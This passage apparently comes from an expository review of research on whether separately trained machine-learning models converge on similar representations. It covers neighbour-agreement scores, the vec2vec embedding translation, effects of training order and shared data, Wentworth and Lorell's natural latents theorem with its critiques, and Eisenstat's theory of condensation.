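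Lower chance overlap explains less than a tenth of the drop in score from 0.135 to 0.008 as the gallery grows. Chance overlap is about k/n, where n is the number of items in the gallery, so with k = 10 it falls from about 0.01 with 1,024 items to 0.00001 with a million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models also kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large galleries, so a large gallery does not inevitably make scores collapse.

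The remaining 0.008 is hundreds of times higher than chance, which could mean the models share some fine detail. However, Koepke and colleagues found that most matches in the largest galleries were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels.

Shi and colleagues offer a better version of the reply. As the gallery grows, an item's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it, so keeping k fixed at ten tests finer distinctions. They measured how quickly agreement fell as a gallery grew from 256 photographs to 16,384. The slope in the table is the exponent of the power law that best fits this fall.

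| Pair of models | Slope | Fall in the score when the gallery doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that differ only in seed | −0.01 | Under 1% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 33% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 50% |

On this account, the results for small and large galleries differ because they measure similarity at different levels of detail. Vision and language models can both represent two pictures as showing lighthouses but differ in which lighthouses they represent as most alike.

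Missing information might explain the disagreement, since a short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with increasingly long descriptions of photographs from ImageNet. Agreement between language and vision models rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that both kinds of model encode fine detail but organise it differently.

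Their own figures suggest that the divide between coarse and fine is not so sharp. Another of their scores measures whether two models rank the distances between pictures in the same order. For the averages of whole categories, a vision model and a language model scored 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. For pictures within a category, agreement between vision and language reached 77–85% of the level for vision models. So relative to two vision models, a vision model and a language model agreed about as well within categories as across them.

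### Translating between models without a dictionary

The strongest evidence that separately trained models represent things alike comes from models that handle the same kind of data. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that converts one model's embeddings into another's. An embedding is the list of numbers a model produces for a whole text. Vec2vec learns from a million embeddings from each model, but the two sets come from different texts, so it never receives an example of a correct conversion.

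Instead, vec2vec learns from the overall shape of the two sets of embeddings. It translates between them through a shared space. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec adjusts until they are hard to tell apart. Translating an embedding there and back must also recover the original, and similar embeddings must stay similar after translation. Matching by shape works only if the shape is irregular. Two rings of 59 evenly spaced points, like those in networks that learn modular addition, would fit together in 118 ways.

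Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to translate embeddings between every pair of five text models. They counted a translation as correct if it was closer to the right text's embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in the batch. Accuracy was between 82% and 100%. Some of these successes mean little, because three of the models share an underlying design, BERT, and their embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. Between models with different underlying designs, untranslated embeddings almost never matched. For example, translating from IBM's Granite model to Google's GTR raised accuracy from 0% to 99%.

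Finding one passage among thousands requires much more than agreement on broad categories, so text models of different designs evidently share much fine structure. But the translations worked less well on material unlike the search questions and Wikipedia passages on which Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec. On medical records, accuracy fell to 60% for translations from Granite to GTR and was only 1% for some other pairs. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

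The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, 50,000 embeddings from one of the models were enough for 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave only 1%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which can rotate and stretch a space but not bend it. Two models could therefore have a low CKA score even if their embeddings can be translated accurately, as with the colour-and-shape networks.

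### What the models already have in common

These results do not show that models would end up alike if they learned things in a different order. Most of the models learned from text and pictures that people had put on the internet, often on the same websites. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. People who write captions also influence the models by choosing what to mention. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and prefer designs that suit existing hardware, which could also make models more alike.

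Shared training data could even explain why more capable models represent things more alike, without ability itself causing the similarity. More capable models usually train on larger datasets, and two huge collections of web pages probably have more in common than two small ones.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the evidence is compatible with the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which is much weaker than the Platonic claim. *Reality and Practice* proposes that models are converging on how people use words and images, which changes over time, rather than on an ideal picture of the world.

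The models are also trained on data in similar orders. Most of the data is shuffled, so each model trains on a mix of chemistry, cookery and computer code throughout. We therefore can't infer from their agreement what would happen to a model that learned all its chemistry first.

The models' training did differ in some ways, since vision and language models have different inputs and Huh and colleagues' vision models had different training goals. Their partial agreement is evidence that these differences do not completely determine how the models represent things. Huh and colleagues also mention children who were born blind and gained sight later. The children quickly learned to match shapes they saw with shapes they had felt, which suggests that late sight can connect with earlier knowledge from touch. But some such children have lasting difficulty with faces, which suggests that their vision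 does not become typical in every way.

Training on the same data in shuffled order doesn't guarantee that models will agree. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far apart the next-token predictions were in models that differed only in seed. After a brief phase in which every model gave all tokens about the same probability, the predictions quickly became more alike, then sharply diverged, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never did. This is evidence about behaviour, not representations, but it fits the idea that larger models are more likely to converge.

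Shi and colleagues show that more data does not always make separately trained models represent things alike. They trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress each input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. If the first half of such a network doubles one of these numbers, the second half can halve it, so the task does not fix the scale of the internal space in each direction. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each data size were similar enough to count as a match on distances, neighbours or CKA. Even with unlimited data, none of 500 pairs matched. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably once the networks had about 4,000 examples.

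With that much data, pairs of runs under either method kept nearly the same information about the input and differed only in how they stretched it, so they converged at the informational level. Whether they also converged at the representational level depended on the training method. Larger networks may be less sensitive to the method. In Shi and colleagues' image networks, all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images met the standard for shared neighbours even without weight decay.

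### A comparison that varies the order

A clean test would give every model the same documents. Some models could read most of the computer code before most of the ordinary prose, and others the reverse, with several seeds for each order and a long common phase of shuffled training at the end. Researchers could then calculate

effect of order = (average similarity within an order) − (average similarity between orders)

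Suppose models that learned in the same order share 60% of their neighbours on average. If models that learned in different orders also share 60%, order has had no effect that this score can detect, but if they share only 40%, order has had a systematic effect. Without the same-order comparison, a reader could easily mistake 40% for strong evidence of convergence, since it is far above the 16% that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models.

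Agreement on broad categories could also hide an effect on fine distinctions, so the researchers would need to compute the score for several values of k in a large gallery. They would need to choose in advance which layers to compare, to avoid selecting those that happened to match best. They would also need to use linear probes to check whether the models differed in what information they represented or only in how they arranged it.

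Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would test the Platonic hypothesis more directly than another comparison of finished models. If larger models converge on a single representation, the effect of order should shrink as model size increases. Training more models on separate collections of documents would show how much of the remaining agreement comes from shared data.

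## When one learner's concepts can be translated into another's

Comparing trained models can show how alike they are, but not whether the next learner will resemble them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, has looked for conditions under which any two learners in the same world would have concepts that can be translated into each other's. If most learners met such conditions, the order in which they learned things would have little effect on the information in their shared concepts.

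### Three claims in one hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything that matters far away from it.
- **Human compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** many different kinds of learner find and use approximately the same summaries.

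A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone who wants to know what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only the gear's angle. According to Wentworth, this is because noise and chaos wipe out most details before they can affect anything distant. If balls bounce around in a closed box for long enough, nobody can predict where each one is, but their number and total energy stay the same.

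The world could allow useful abstractions without all learners arriving at the same ones. One reader, commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, accepted that such abstractions exist but doubted that there is only one set of them. Another gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine an island to one side of their route and track its position against the stars. The navigators had great trouble understanding bird's-eye maps, and Western anthropologists had as much trouble understanding the imagined island, although both methods work for crossing the ocean. A third reader expected "tree" to be a natural abstraction but was less sure about "justice", which may depend on instincts whose evolution was path-dependent and chaotic.

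Wentworth replied that the hypothesis doesn't require every mind to use every natural abstraction. People who have never encountered snow have no concept of it. The claim is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people won't have concepts of snow that are extremely close but different. If Wentworth is right, a learner's history could determine which natural abstractions it has, but wouldn't give it a slightly different version of one.

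### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that bears on the third claim. They imagine two ideal Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same things and divide them into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be two patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Each learner explains the parts with a latent variable, or latent, which the learner infers instead of observing directly, such as the bicycle's colour. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the parts but may use different latents.

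A latent Λ **mediates** between the parts if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other. A latent Λ′ is **redundant** if each part alone determines its value. To allow for approximation, Wentworth and Lorell use the entropy H(Λ′ | X₁) to measure how much uncertainty about Λ′ remains once X₁ is known. This is 0 bits if X₁ determines Λ′, and 1 bit if it leaves two equally likely values.

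A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. A thermometer in any large enough region gives nearly the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the motions of molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant one.

There is also a weaker kind of redundancy, in which a learner can recover the latent when any one part is missing. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias, but a single roll doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem uses the stronger kind. With only two parts, the two kinds are the same.

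### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The theorem is that if Λ mediates between the parts and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. Anyone who knows the value of Λ can work out the value of Λ′.

Suppose two people each work out Λ′, one from X₁ alone and the other from X₂ alone. Because Λ′ is redundant, they always get the same answer. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. Independent answers can always agree only if there is just one possible answer. If Λ′ could still be red with a probability of 70% or blue with a probability of 30%, for example, the two people would disagree 42% of the time. So the value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

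The approximate version limits how much uncertainty can remain:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The first term on the right is the information that X₁ and X₂ give about each other once Λ is known, so it is zero if Λ mediates perfectly. The other two terms are zero if Λ′ is perfectly redundant. So if the conditions nearly hold, the conclusion nearly holds too.

So if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever mediator Bob has chosen. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂ once he knows X₁. He could also use X₂. If Alice wants a latent that Bob can work out in either case, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is what redundancy requires.

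The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's doesn't, so Alice may be unable to work out his from hers. Each latent determines the other only when both are natural.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose probability of heads, or bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000, which are the parts in the theorem, and notes which side came up more often in each.

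The same side wins in both batches about 98% of the time, and nearly all the exceptions involve coins that are close to fair. Averaged over all possible coins, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the other. The bias mediates perfectly, because earlier flips say nothing about later ones to someone who already knows it. By the theorem, the bias should therefore almost determine the winning side of the first batch. The formula above gives a limit of 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits, since the first batch leaves no doubt about its own winner. (Wentworth and Lorell's simpler formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives about 0.12.)

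The reverse doesn't hold, because knowing that heads won doesn't show whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time. The winning side accounts for only about 1 of the nearly 4 bits of information the batches share.

| Latent | Are the batches independent given this? | Can either batch alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| The side that won the first batch | No | Almost always |
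| A full record of the first batch | Yes | No, only the first batch can |

The bias comes closest to being a natural latent, but it isn't an exact one because 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03. A rounded bias would be easier to recover from either batch, but it would explain less of the connection between the batches.

### Learners who almost agree

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss the order of learning, so the ways it could matter here are inferences from their theorem's assumptions. One is that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about other things.

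In *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell show that learners with nearly the same predictions can have different natural latents. Suppose Alice and Bob both expect to see two files, each a million random bits long. Alice thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the second file will be a copy of the first, and Bob thinks the chance is one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by less than 0.04 bits. But Alice needs a latent that carries the contents of a copied file, about 1,000 bits on average, while Bob can do almost perfectly well with no latent.

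A follow-up, *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024), gives a partial remedy. Suppose a forecaster takes a weighted average of several models of share prices, and "market conditions" is a natural latent for that average. If it remains a natural latent however the weights change, it is also a natural latent for each model. Learners might therefore be able to rely on concepts that remain natural when their estimates of rare possibilities change.

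Path dependence could matter here if learners never agree on their predictions. For example, Mutlu's pairs of digit networks and Fehlauer and colleagues' smaller language models still made different predictions after long training. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply in such cases, but the different predictions don't prove that the learners' concepts differ.

### Who decides what the parts are

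One objection in Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner's 2023 critique of Wentworth's theory is that whether information is redundant depends on how a system is divided into parts. Suppose two particles on a line are always close together, either both to the left of zero or both to the right. The position of either particle shows which side they are on, so that fact is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. The midpoint shows which side they are on, but the distance may not, in which case the fact is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

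Wentworth replied that the universe strongly favours some divisions because things mostly affect what is near them, so it would be strange to use a variable that mixes the states of five widely separated places. The critics remained sceptical, since physicists use midpoints all the time. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth also describes people as picking the chunks of the world that have small summaries. A learner must therefore find good chunks before the theorem can apply.

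Early experience may matter most in determining whether two learners share the parts that the theorem requires. Thiessen and Erickson's infants divided the same stream of syllables differently after listening to other words for two minutes. If two learners permanently divide speech into different units, they don't share those parts, and the theorem can't guarantee that their concepts will match.

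However, some concepts should stay the same under almost any division of the input. A learner can find a coin's bias whether it splits the flips into odd and even or into first and second halves. A listener can probably recognise a speaker's voice from any stretch of speech, wherever the words begin and end. A lasting difference in segmentation would be more likely to affect concepts tied to particular units, such as the meanings of words.

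### When there is no natural latent

Learners who agree about the parts may still have no natural latent to find. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some fact is always the same in both parts and fully explains the connection between them.

Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree 90% of the time. If the first station's report is used as the latent, it mediates perfectly between the two reports, but the second report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Using no latent would leave 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Either error is large, since each report contains only 1 bit.

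One learner might treat the first station's report as the weather, and another might use the second's. Both latents mediate, but neither determines the other. The concept a learner ends up with could then depend on which station it encountered first, and the theorem would not rule this out.

The size of the parts also matters. If Carol compares two single flips, one leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the other, compared with 0.058 bits for two batches of 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into large chunks for this reason. A learner that always works with very small pieces may miss a concept that would be obvious in larger ones.

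### Present but hard to use

The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why it often might. A natural latent contains the least information that can connect the parts, so limited capacity favors using it. It also contains all the redundant information, which is useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

But the theorem limits how much harm an unfortunate training history could do. Suppose a network reads X₁, compresses it into an internal state and predicts X₂ perfectly from that state alone. The state is then a mediator, so it must determine any natural latent, even if the network has also memorised a lot of useless detail. The order of training could still affect that detail and how the network organises the information.

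This allows for networks as different as the two that draw a skull in Kumar and colleagues' work. Each network draws a single fixed picture, so there is no uncertainty for a latent to capture, and the theorem doesn't usefully constrain them. The theorem would become relevant if the networks had to draw many different skulls, because the shape of one eye would then provide information about the other.

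Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that information theory ignores how a learner represents its information. If one learner stored a concept in encrypted form, the stored version would still determine the concept, but nobody could recover it in practice without the key. Wentworth fully agreed and was already working on the problem. The 2025 theorem doesn't solve it, because it guarantees that a translation exists but not that a linear probe or any other practical method could find it. The theorem therefore supports only a weak form of informational convergence.

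Another of the critics' objections was that the earlier theorems mostly described what happens at unlimited distances, where even the rotation of a gear no longer matters. This objection has lost some of its force because the 2025 theorem gives bounds for two finite parts and allows for errors. The critics also pointed out that there had been no major experiments, although Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. Wentworth replied that there had been some fairly simple checks on digit networks, intended more to guide the theory than to convince others. Another reader of the critique argued that a theory about what all minds learn needs to cover learning itself, including how much data and computation each abstraction takes to learn.

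### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by asking how to organise information so that it is easy to use. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk fetches notebooks to answer them. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

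Suppose the answers to questions A and B take ten pages each, and four of those pages are the same.

| Notebooks | Pages fetched for A | For B | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing everything | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A separate notebook for each question | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One shared notebook and one for the rest of each answer | 10 | 10 | 16 |

The third arrangement, which puts the common material in its own notebook, is the best for every set of questions. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents, and their size is measured by entropy instead of pages. The total entropy of the latents used to answer a set of questions can't be lower than the total information in the answers. A condensation is perfect if it achieves this minimum for every set of questions.

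Eisenstat proved that if two libraries are perfect condensations of the same material, the notebooks with at least the same tags as a given notebook together contain the same information in both libraries. An approximate version of the result holds for libraries that are nearly perfect.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of condensation, in which there is only one shared latent. Condensation can also handle concepts at several levels. In their example, 36 points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the same data, but to recover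 one late point it needs the information from all the points before it.

Condensation has some of the same limits as natural latents. According to Demski, a perfect or even nearly perfect condensation isn't always possible, and the theory doesn't account for how much computation is required. Demski also notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and prefers to think of the variables as questions that matter to the learner. This suggests that history can also have an effect through the questions a learner comes to ask. A Polynesian navigator and a sailor with a chart may have learned to ask different questions about the same ocean, and the theorem applies only to learners who ask the same questions.

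Eisenstat's more recent *Research directions in condensation* (2026) suggests that learners with different concepts may still be able to translate between them. Eisenstat considers a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. One learner might summarise the walk by recording the position at the halfway point, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another might choose different times. Their latents don't match one to one, but a few of one learner's latents nearly determine each of the other's. For instance, a learner that knows the walker's position after 480 steps and after 530 can estimate the position after 500 with a typical error of about 3.5 steps, compared with 22 for a learner that knows only the starting point.

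If the order of experience decided which times each learner recorded, the learners could permanently keep different concepts and still translate each other's concepts fairly well. Eisenstat doesn't yet know whether a closer match is possible for random walks, or how far the result extends to more complicated data.
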